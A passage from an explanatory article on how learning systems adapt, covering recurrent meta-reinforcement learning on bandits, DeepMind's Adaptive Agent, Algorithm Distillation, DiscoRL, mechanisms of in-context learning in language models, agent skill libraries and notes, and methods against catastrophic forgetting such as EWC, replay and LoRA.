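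Two 2016 papers, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), moved the inner loop out of the weights by using a *recurrent* network. Such a network has a *hidden state*, a set of internal numbers that it carries from step to step and updates each time. The network receives the current observation, its own last action and the reward that followed. It keeps its hidden state throughout a task and resets it before the next.

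The outer loop adjusts the weights by ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the total reward over the whole task, including the early part when the network has little information about it. The researchers then freeze the weights, so that only the hidden state changes. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, the network did no better than chance on their bandit problems.

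A bandit with two arms shows what the hidden state has to contain. One arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the player does not know which is which. Wang and colleagues included exactly this problem in their tests. Let H be the hypothesis that the left arm is the good one, with a starting probability of 0.5. The player pulls the left arm and wins. By Bayes' rule,

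P(H | win) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The player pulls the left arm again and loses. A loss has probability 0.1 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false, so

P(H | win, loss) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The loss exactly cancels the win. A second win would instead have raised the probability to 81/82, or about 0.99.

Each win on the left or loss on the right multiplies the odds of H by 9, and any other result divides them by 9. The player needs to remember only one number, h, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 when the odds rise, and goes down by 1 when they fall. The probability of H is 9ʰ/(9ʰ + 1). Both arms give equally good evidence, so the best policy is to pull left when h is positive, right when it is negative, and either arm when it is zero.

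A network with fixed weights can do all of this. The rule for updating h is the same at every pull, so the weights can encode it, while the hidden state stores h itself.

Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the Bayesian probabilities are the frequencies in the training episodes, and the outer loop fits the network to those frequencies. Among 1,000 training episodes that begin with a pull of the left arm, the left arm is good in 500, and about 450 of those begin with a win. About 50 of the other 500 also begin with a win. The left arm is therefore good in 90% of the episodes that begin with a win, and a network earns the most reward if it acts on that probability. A second pull of the left arm loses in about 45 of the 450 episodes and 45 of the 50, so after a win and a loss, the left arm is equally likely to be good or bad.

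*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument that the memory of a well-trained network comes to hold *sufficient statistics*, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the next decision, as h does here. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this claim on prediction and bandit tasks. The trained networks behaved like ideal Bayesian learners and had a similar internal structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

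The match is less exact on harder problems. Duan and colleagues gave each arm a random probability of reward between 0 and 1 and compared their network with standard methods. These included the Gittins index, which closely approximates the best Bayesian strategy, and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one. The table gives the average total reward.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Recurrent network |
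|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did clearly worse than the Gittins index only on the largest problem. When the researchers trained the same design to imitate the Gittins strategy, it caught up, so the network was large enough and the shortfall came from the outer loop's training method.

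A network of this kind also learns to explore, which means trying an action for the information it brings. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the outer loop needs no separate reward for exploration, because a network that must do well over several attempts gains by finding out early what works. Wang and colleagues tested this with eleven arms. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm gave 5. A first pull of the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any other arm, but the trained network pulled it once and then chose the arm that gave 5 for the rest of the episode.

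### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea to a much larger setting than these bandits, a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand 2.0. It extends the world from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) with rules that change from task to task. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and be replaced by a purple cube and a new black cube. A task can hide some or all of its rules from the player. Combinations of goals and rules give more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

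In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates a black cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs. The agent has to experiment, and a wrong guess can make that attempt unwinnable. Each attempt, or *trial*, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned from a failed trial in the next one.

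The Adaptive Agent takes pixels as input. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which lets it draw on a long stretch of its recent experience. The version that the team compared with people had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at the simulator's 30 frames a second, even if each step is a single frame. Its tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, and it had between one and six trials at each. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach anything, so the training procedure favoured tasks from which it estimated the agent could still learn a lot. Agents trained without this selection did much worse.

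With its weights frozen, the agent played 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 trials on each. On more than 80% of the tasks, its score on the last trial was higher when it was given more trials. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both the agent and people. Both improved from trial to trial, and the agent's median score rose at least as steeply as the people's, especially over the first few trials.

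The comparison is better evidence of how quickly the agent and the human players improve than of how skilled they are. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also published a version that measures each group against its own best result. The agent solved some tasks that people could not, probably because these required fine control. People solved a few that the agent could not, including Spacer Tool, in which the player must use one object to move another. The team describes this situation as extremely rare in XLand.

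### Copying a learning algorithm

The Adaptive Agent learned by trial and error in both loops. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced the outer loop with imitation. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved the complete record, from the first clumsy attempts to the skilled play at the end. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these records by minimising

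−Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where aₜ is the action that the original learner took, oₜ is the observation at that moment, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to then.

The actions in each record improve over time, so to predict the next one accurately, the transformer has to infer from the history how good the learner has become and what it would do if it were slightly better. In a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed. It uses its own history as input and takes the action it predicts an improving learner would take next. Each action is added to that history, and the transformer's play improves from one episode to the next.

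In one test environment, an agent in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Their positions make 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, of which training covered fewer than 2,000. The transformer reached nearly the best possible score on mostly unseen tasks, with less experience than the algorithm whose records it had imitated. Those records had to show the algorithm improving, since a transformer trained only on records of expert play failed to learn in most settings. The transformer also needed a memory spanning two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal policy. Laskin and colleagues regard this as the method's main limitation, since episodes in most environments of interest are long.

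### Learning the learning rule

In MAML, the inner loop uses a rule that people designed, gradient descent on a known loss. Other researchers have tried to have the system learn the rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method that learns both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues presented a much stronger successor, DiscoRL, in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article.

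In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the teacher, takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent is trained to match. The Atari players of 2015 got their targets from the formula r + γ max Q(s′, a′) instead. An agent trains on one game in the inner loop, and the outer loop adjusts the teacher so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

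A version called Disco57 used 57 Atari games in the outer loop. According to a summary of the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents trained with this rule scored 13.86 on Atari, more than agents with earlier hand-designed rules. The figure is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is the score of a human player. Because the rule came from the same games, its success on three benchmarks absent from the outer loop (ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack) is better evidence that it generalizes. Disco103, which came from a more varied set of environments, performed better still. Agents reuse the learning rule but still have to train their own weights on each new game, so DiscoRL does not provide the adaptation within minutes that the Adaptive Agent showed.

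Several papers from 2026 build on this work. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* searches for rules in the form of short programs, which people can read more easily than a teacher network. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* applies Disco103 to cooperative tasks, where each agent's environment keeps changing because its partner is also learning. *GREMLIN* replaces the human-designed games in DiscoRL's outer loop with sixteen environments made from random neural networks. If that worked, training environments would be practically unlimited, but the paper leaves open whether longer training on them could produce a competitive rule.

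### Do these systems adapt only within the family they trained on?

The outer loop of meta-learning fits a system to a particular family of tasks. The main objection is that the system adapts only within that family, and may do badly outside it without any sign that it is failing.

The ideal player for the bandit with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 can settle on the worse arm of a machine whose left arm pays with probability 0.6 and whose right arm pays with probability 0.9. If it starts on the left, it will usually win, and it counts every win as strong evidence that the left arm is better. With ties broken by a coin toss, it settles on the left arm for good about one time in six, and then loses 0.3 of expected reward on every pull. Once wins on the left outnumber losses by ten, it calculates odds of more than three billion to one that the left arm is better. Those odds are wrong because the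 calculation assumes a machine like the ones it trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general problem in which such agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were. The paper proposes changes to the training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, and reports that these worked in simple decision experiments.

Trained networks show the same weakness to a limited extent. In most of Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits, the two arms' chances of a reward added up to 1. Networks trained with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 also did well when the chances were 0.6 and 0.4. They did worse on machines whose arms had unrelated chances, where a loss on one arm gives no information about the other. In this experiment, networks could adapt to new values within a familiar structure, but their training did harm when the structure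 changed.

Laskin and colleagues made the test harder, using ten-armed bandits. In training, the rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in the test they were under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. Duan and colleagues' recurrent method learned well on the training problems but not on the test problems. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well on the test problems as the algorithm it had imitated. A likely reason is that the recurrent network was trained to maximise reward, which encourages a preference for odd arms, while the imitated algorithm starts every problem with no preference. If so, how a system is trained matters as well as which tasks it is trained on.

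The Adaptive Agent was tested on two sets of held-out tasks. The first set had 1,000 new tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, so those results show adaptation within that family. The second set, of 30 hand-made tasks, is a stronger test, though it uses the same objects and types of rule. The agent did well on most of the hand-made tasks but failed on Spacer Tool, for which training had given it almost no practice. How long the agent kept improving also depended on its training. Agents that had practised with up to six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials, while agents that had practised with up to 24 and had a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour.

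The agent went beyond its training in one respect. It did better in later trials when a skilled copy had controlled its character in the first, although training had never included such demonstrations. The team saw some striking successes in early tests with human demonstrations, but found that the demonstrations could not make up for the limits of the training tasks.

Supporters of meta-learning can accept most of this and reply that the family of training tasks can be made wider. The Adaptive Agents Team compared training on 200 million tasks with training on 25 billion. Among agents of the same size, those trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks. The gain was greatest on the tasks that were hardest for the agents, and larger networks gained more than smaller ones. Disco103's advantage over Disco57 also suggests that wider training helps. *DiscoGen* (2026) applies the idea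 to systems that design learning algorithms. It generates practice problems for them automatically and tests the resulting algorithms on hidden tasks. In one example, the system works on the Atari games Breakout and Freeway, and the hidden test includes a third game, Asterix.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the number of tasks is a poor measure of how varied they are. XLand's 10⁴⁰ tasks are combinations of four shapes, three colours and a handful of relations such as "near" and "touching", and using one object as a tool still hardly ever came up. Someone has to notice that a kind of situation is missing and then add it. Random environments like GREMLIN's would remove this need only if they happened to contain the structures that matter in real environments.

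Training on a wider family of tasks can also make adaptation slower. A player who knows that one arm wins with chance 0.9 and the other with chance 0.1, but not which is which, learns about both arms from a single win. After a win on the left, this player puts the chance of another win there at 0.82 and the chance of a win on the right at 0.18. A player who thinks each arm could independently have any chance between 0 and 1 puts the chance of another win on the left at 0.67 and has learned nothing about the right. The second player adapts more slowly to the familiar machine but is less likely to be misled by an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues' networks showed the same trade-off, since those trained on unrelated arms did worse on every kind of linked bandit than those trained on linked arms.

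How varied the training tasks should be depends on where the system will work. Engineers who randomise friction and lighting in robot simulations choose ranges around the conditions they expect the robot to meet. Developers of language models train them much more broadly, on text that covers far more kinds of task than XLand does, although nobody assembled that text as a set of practice tasks.

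## How does a language model adapt while its weights stay fixed?

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it, and produces a reply by repeating this step. Suppose the text in its context window is "blick 2 = 4, blick 5 = 25, blick 3 =". *Blick* is a made-up word, so the model did not learn a meaning for it in training. A capable model will still probably continue with 9, because the examples suggest that blick means squaring. Without the examples, nothing in the text would indicate that the answer is 9.

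The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a *vector*, and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, components called *attention heads* score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and add information from the relevant tokens to the current token's vector. The model computes these scores from the text, using a formula fixed by the weights. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. In the example, that vector belongs to the last "=", and by then it contains information from both earlier examples. With other examples, the same weights would have produced a different vector and so a different answer. The recurrent networks in the previous section used their hidden state in a similar way, but that state had a fixed size, whereas a language model adds a vector for each new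 token.

OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, with showing that a large model could do many kinds of task, such as adding small numbers and translating English into French, from demonstrations in its input alone. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that researchers had already seen signs of the ability in GPT-2. It was unclear where the ability came from, because the models had been trained only to predict text. *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review from July 2026, still presents the main explanations as hypotheses.

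### Circuits that copy and continue patterns

The best understood mechanism is the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first head adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Okafor" shows that it followed "Dr". When "Dr" appears again, the second head finds the token that followed it last time and raises that token's probability. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

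Exact copying could answer a second "blick 5 =" but not "blick 3 =", since 9 has not appeared yet. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads also match things that are merely alike, and that these heads account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, just as the model suddenly got better at using its context. When they changed the network's design so the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their case circumstantial. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later analysed how the head forms in a simplified network, and found that the training time needed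 grows with the square of the context length.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output seems to encode the task that the examples demonstrate. For the blick prompt, the output would encode something like "square the number". Adding this output to a model's computation can make the model do the task with no examples in the prompt. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had reported that several of the most influential heads did not behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

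Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function-vector heads separately in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights lost about as much accuracy as they did with random heads disabled.

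Earlier work had suggested the opposite. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing the top induction heads significantly reduced performance. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such losses to heads that act partly as induction heads and partly as function-vector heads. They attribute much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, to this choice of measure. Induction heads do matter more for that measure in most of the models, but it is a poor indicator of how well a model learns a task from ten examples. Induction heads may still be a stage in training, since many of them turned into function-vector heads and none changed in the other direction.

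Attention heads may not be the whole mechanism either. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the single strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the non-attention part of the same layer had a similar or larger effect. These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and Yin and Steinhardt found that the balance between the two kinds of head changes with model size.

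### Recognising a task or learning it

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model responds to a prompt full of examples by inferring what the examples have in common. In their account, this ability comes from predicting the training text. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer early on what sort of document it is dealing with.

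Suppose training has made doubling a likelier meaning for an unknown operation than squaring, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. "Blick 2 = 4" fits both, so it changes nothing. Suppose that "blick 5 = 25" has a probability of 0.95 if blick means squaring, and 0.01 if it means doubling and the text contains a misprint. Then

P(squaring | both examples) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

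One informative example is enough because the model already has both operations and only has to work out which one applies.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial collection of text in which hidden themes run through the documents. Both transformers and LSTMs trained on this text learned from examples in context. LSTMs are an older type of network without attention heads, so the result suggests that induction heads are not the only way a network can learn in context.

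Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the theory in real language models. A Bayesian learner's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it could hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely each is. The ideal bandit player from the previous section follows this rule. After one win on the left arm, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the left arm being the good one. Another pull there has a 0.82 chance of raising this to 81/82 and a 0.18 chance of lowering it to 0.5, so the weighted average is still 0.9. The language models broke this rule in three experiments, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the cases they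 tested, though a model could still pick out likely tasks without keeping its probabilities consistent.

A third account is that the model runs a learning algorithm on the examples. Take the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and a learner that predicts y = wx and starts with w = 0. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

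so the learner turns 3 into 6. The same prediction can be written without w:

0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 6.

In this form, each earlier answer, 2 or 4, counts in proportion to the product of its own input and the new input. A simplified attention head can do this calculation because it adds up information from earlier tokens in proportion to a relevance score. A layer with suitable weights can therefore produce the result of a training step without changing them.

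*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presented such a construction, along with evidence that attention-only networks learn it when trained on simple regression problems. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work that extends the idea to GPT-style models. But *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a network needs particular weights to run such an algorithm, and the experiments it cites trained networks on random linear regression problems, which are very different from ordinary text. Even for linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the networks use a different method, which also accounts for how the slope of the loss changes.

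These accounts are partly compatible. Bayesian inference describes the answer a good learner should reach, gradient descent is one procedure for approaching that answer, and attention heads are parts of the model that could carry out the procedure. But researchers disagree about how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt and how much it only recognises from training.

### One agent, two tasks and a correction

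Suppose the company with the delivery robot also uses a language-model agent, and its London manager asks the agent how many of June's deliveries were late. The software around the model, called the *harness*, puts the request into the context window with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a command to open the delivery log. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a figure. The figure is too low, so the manager explains that the log uses UTC, which is an hour behind London in summer. The harness adds this message to the context too, and the model's second figure is correct.

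A month later, the manager opens a new session and asks for July's figure. If the model has only its weights and the new request, it will probably make the same mistake, so the earlier correction has to be supplied again.

Continuing the old session would do this, but its history will eventually outgrow the context window. The harness can then have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, a process called *compaction*. This works if the summary includes the line about UTC. Later results from the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show that how much earlier reasoning a harness keeps can also affect test scores.

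The agent could instead save a note: "The delivery log uses UTC. Convert to London time." When the July request arrives, the harness searches the saved notes for text that resembles the request and pastes the best matches into the context. It can search manuals and old reports the same way. The model treats the note much like a message the manager had just typed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes another option, which is to store a compressed version of the numbers that attention heads computed for a text. A model can sometimes combine several of these stores and use knowledge from all of them.

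The agent could also write a program that opens the log, converts the times and counts the late parcels. In July the model would only have to run the program with a new date. A model following a note can still make an arithmetic mistake, but the program does the conversion outside the model, the same way every time. The context still has to contain a description of the program, or the model won't use it.

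### What a library of programs retains

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can build such programs for themselves. In its system, SpeedRunner, one model attempts tasks using a library of *skills*, which are programs with documentation. After every ten attempts, a second model writes code to search the complete logs, and adds, edits or deletes skills. In one environment, the second model tested instruction-parsing programs on past instructions and found that "go to X after you pick up Y" lists the steps in reverse order. No method was allowed to replay an earlier task, because real environments seldom permit it.

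The main experiment on change used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of primary-school science. The agent, based on GPT-5.4-mini, practised on 200 electricity tasks, then switched to classification tasks, carrying over its library of programs unchanged. At first, every method performed about as well, and cost about as much, as an agent that had learned nothing, because the two kinds of task share few procedures and the old skills helped little. SpeedRunner then did best on the new tasks and finished with about 40 programs. ASI, which only adds programs, finished with about 160 and a lower success rate.

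Huang and colleagues then went back to the electricity tasks to see what the agents had kept.

| Method | What it keeps | Change in success on electricity tasks | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner | Programs, with revisions | −3.3 points | −27.1% |
| ASI | Programs, additions only | +4.4 points | +40.6% |
| Prompt optimisation | Written advice | −5.6 points | +6.8% |

With 30 test tasks in each of three runs, the net changes in success are three, four and five tasks out of 90, which is too few to show which method retains skills best. The differences in cost are larger. SpeedRunner's cost on the old tasks fell even though it had been learning something else in between.

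With Gemini-3-Flash as the model, written advice gave a significantly higher final success rate than SpeedRunner's programs in all three of the study's environments, though SpeedRunner used far less text. Huang and colleagues suggest that a capable model can hand over too much to fixed routines. In the survival game Crafter, the Gemini agent cut its calls to the model by 94% over training, but the game requires quick reactions to events such as zombie attacks. Results varied a lot between runs for every method, and the researchers could not afford to test flagship models.

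### Whether agents use the skills they are given

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents whose harness grows while the model stays frozen. The harness grows in stages, up to 520 tools, 42 skills (written procedures in files that the agent can open) and 62 specialist agents. By the last stage, systems based on GPT-5 opened almost none of the skills on offer. When the researchers offered only the skills they had marked as relevant to each task, the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.5, opened 82% of them, while Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, opened 15%.

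Codex with GPT-5 solved 18.9% of a set of business tasks whether it had only the relevant skills or the whole library. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger library causes little interference. But skill files can hardly distract an agent that doesn't open them, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do. Ke and colleagues matched skills to tasks by keyword, so some of the unopened skills may have been unnecessary.

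Tools had a clearer effect, because their descriptions are always in the context. Giving a GPT-5 agent the full catalogue of tools, instead of only those each task required, raised its success rate on business tasks from 26.0% to 30.2% but nearly tripled the amount of text it processed. On a second set of tasks, Codex's performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 34.7% as its pool of specialist agents grew, although every specialist it had used before was still available. Ke and colleagues call this *harness-induced forgetting*. But Codex solved only about 4% or 5% of the 63 tasks in that set, so the 34.7% figure depends on a handful of cases.

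### How far can context and notes go?

No context window can hold everything an agent has seen. In Huang and colleagues' Crafter runs, three of the rival methods exceeded the model's context limit, after which the steps meant to update their skills or advice had no effect. The best counterargument is that an agent doesn't need all its experience in context at once. SpeedRunner keeps the complete logs on disk, searches them with code, and hides minor programs from the model that does the tasks. This works well for facts the agent can look up one at a time, such as a log's time zone, but the argument is less convincing for work that depends on many connected details at once, such as understanding a large body of research.

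An agent can also fail to find what it has stored. If the July request mentions "late parcels" and the note is about "UTC", a search for similar text may miss the note, and the agent may not search at all. Changing the agent's instructions can help. GEPA, which rewrites them in response to feedback, raised the share of skills that GPT-5 opened from almost none to 31%, although only 64% of the skills it opened were relevant. The figure for GPT-5.5 suggests that the choice of model also matters a great deal.

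Sometimes the note itself records the wrong lesson. If the agent had written "Add one hour to every time in the log", it would get the right answer in July, but in January, when London is on UTC, punctual parcels would look late. A program with the same error would repeat it every winter. Ke and colleagues found that badly learned skills can be worse than none. With an empty skill folder, Codex solved 16.9% of the business tasks. With skills generated in one go it solved 11.5%, and with skills refined through its own feedback on single episodes, 12.8%. Better evidence helped, and with skills refined through a teacher's feedback on batches of tasks it solved 22.1%. An agent that keeps its original logs can also check a doubtful note against them, but only if someone notices that January's figure is wrong.

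It is harder to say whether a frozen model can form a concept that its weights don't already support. Simple versions of the theories above imply that it can't. In the Bayesian calculation, if squaring starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the examples. In the gradient-descent example, the learner can only multiply its input by some number w. Given 2 → 4 and 5 → 25, the best w is about 4.6, which turns 3 into about 13.8 instead of 9. More examples would change w, but the learner still couldn't square its input unless an earlier layer already supplied the square.

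A real model has more options than this learner because it can combine operations it already has. A model that could multiply but had no concept of squaring could write "multiply the number by itself", save that as a note or program, and build on it later. With enough storage and the ability to run programs, a system with fixed weights could in principle carry out any computation, much as a processor does with fixed circuits. The weights still affect which ideas the model is likely to produce and how well it uses an unfamiliar one.

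One way to test whether context is enough would be to take a model trained only on text from before modern physics and teach it the subject in two ways, by putting textbooks in its context and by training it further on the same books. Skeptics expect further training to work much better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves the question open. It suggests that notes, retrieval and regularly transferring their contents into the weights may together be enough, with cost as the main obstacle. But it also raises the possibility that the problem is the sharp division between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights, since animal brains have no such boundary. In either case, the weights would have to change after deployment, and the model could then lose what it already knew.

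## Can a system keep changing its weights without losing what it knew?

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in small networks that learned one set of addition facts and lost it while learning the next. Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many abilities, and training only reduces the error on the data it is given. If those data contain nothing about an earlier task, nothing in the training process protects the weights that task needs.

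A single weight is enough to show it. Suppose the floors in the delivery robot's first building slope to the left, those in its second building slope to the right, and a weight w corrects the steering. The best correction is w = 1 in the first building (task A) and w = −1 in the second (task B), with losses

L_A = ½(w − 1)² and L_B = ½(w + 1)².

After training in the first building, w = 1. Training in the second building moves w towards −1, because it minimizes only L_B. With a step size of 0.1, w passes zero on the seventh step. When w is close to −1, the loss on task B is almost 0, but the loss on task A has risen from 0 to almost 2, and the robot steers the wrong way in the first building.

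### Penalties on important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed *elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task. With one weight, the robot now minimises

½(w + 1)² + (λF/2)(w − 1)².

F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on the old task depend on this weight. The designer chooses λ, the overall strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

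(w + 1) + λF(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = (λF − 1)/(λF + 1).

If λF = 0, there is no penalty, w = −1, and the robot forgets task A completely. If λF = 3, w = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.125 on task A and 1.125 on task B. A very large λF keeps w near 1, so the robot hardly learns task B at all. Because the two tasks need opposite values of w, changing λF can only reduce the loss on one task by increasing it on the other.

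EWC is more useful when the network has weights that the old task doesn't use. Suppose task A doesn't use a second weight v, and task B only needs w + v = −1. Starting from w = 1 and v = 0, ordinary training moves both weights equally and ends at w = 0 and v = −1, which damages task A. EWC penalizes changes to w but not to v, because F is zero for v. Training then ends at w = 1 and v = −2, where both tasks have zero loss. Large networks may often have such unused weights, but EWC has to identify them correctly.

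A system that keeps changing its weights doesn't always keep what it knew. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) trained a fault detector on a boiler and then on two further tasks. The detector's F1 score for the boiler, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.821. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for protecting earlier learning, barely reduced the average drop on earlier tasks, from 0.139 to 0.135.

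### Replay, separate modules and distillation

In *replay*, the system keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. If a share r of the robot's training examples comes from the first building, the best weight is w = 2r − 1. A share of 75% gives w = 0.5, the same as EWC with λF = 3. The two methods agree because EWC's penalty approximates the error on the old data, and in this example the approximation is exact. In a real network, the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values, whereas stored examples stay accurate.

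The most thorough form of replay is to keep all the data and retrain on it. *ProDER* (2025), a study of fault prediction in electricity grids, uses this as its upper reference point and plain training on each new batch as its lower one. Keeping much less data can be enough. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested systems that look for defects in manufactured goods, and a method with replay had forgetting scores of only 0.023 and 0.038 on two image datasets, where 0 means no loss.

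*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, identifies storage and privacy as the main drawbacks of replay. A hospital, for example, may not be allowed to keep old patient records just to stop a model from forgetting. Researchers have therefore tried to store less. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) presents a method that keeps a small set of examples, chosen or constructed so that training on them changes the model much as training on all the earlier data would. The method doesn't need correct answers for these examples, and on average it did better than every competing method on five text-classification datasets.

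Another way to avoid forgetting is to leave the old weights alone and train a small added part. The usual technique for language models is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA trains two thin tables, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. Removing their product restores the old model exactly.

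In the steering example, this means one correction per building. The robot then has to know which building it is in, and nothing it learns about slopes in one building helps it in another. Chen and colleagues identify this weaker transfer between tasks as a drawback of separation. If the system instead shares one added part across all new tasks, that part can lose what it learned from earlier ones.

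A frozen network works well in factory inspection. Two methods in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* had a forgetting score of exactly zero on one standard dataset, one because its main network never changes and the other because it stores each task separately. But a method can also have a low forgetting score because it never learned the tasks well. Another method's score suggested that later training had improved its performance on earlier tasks, yet the method could barely tell good parts from defective ones.

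*Distillation* trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an old one. To limit forgetting without using any old data, a developer runs the old model on the new inputs and penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs. Individual weights can change freely as long as the outputs stay similar. However, this protects only the behaviour that the new inputs bring out, so the model may still lose its skill with customs forms if nothing in the new data resembles one.

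Distillation can also move what a model learned in context into its weights. A copy of the model reads a worked example and answers a question, and training teaches the model to give the same answer without the example. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of 23 researchers, considers it promising to have a model adapt quickly in context and its developer transfer the results to the weights from time to time.

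### Loss of plasticity

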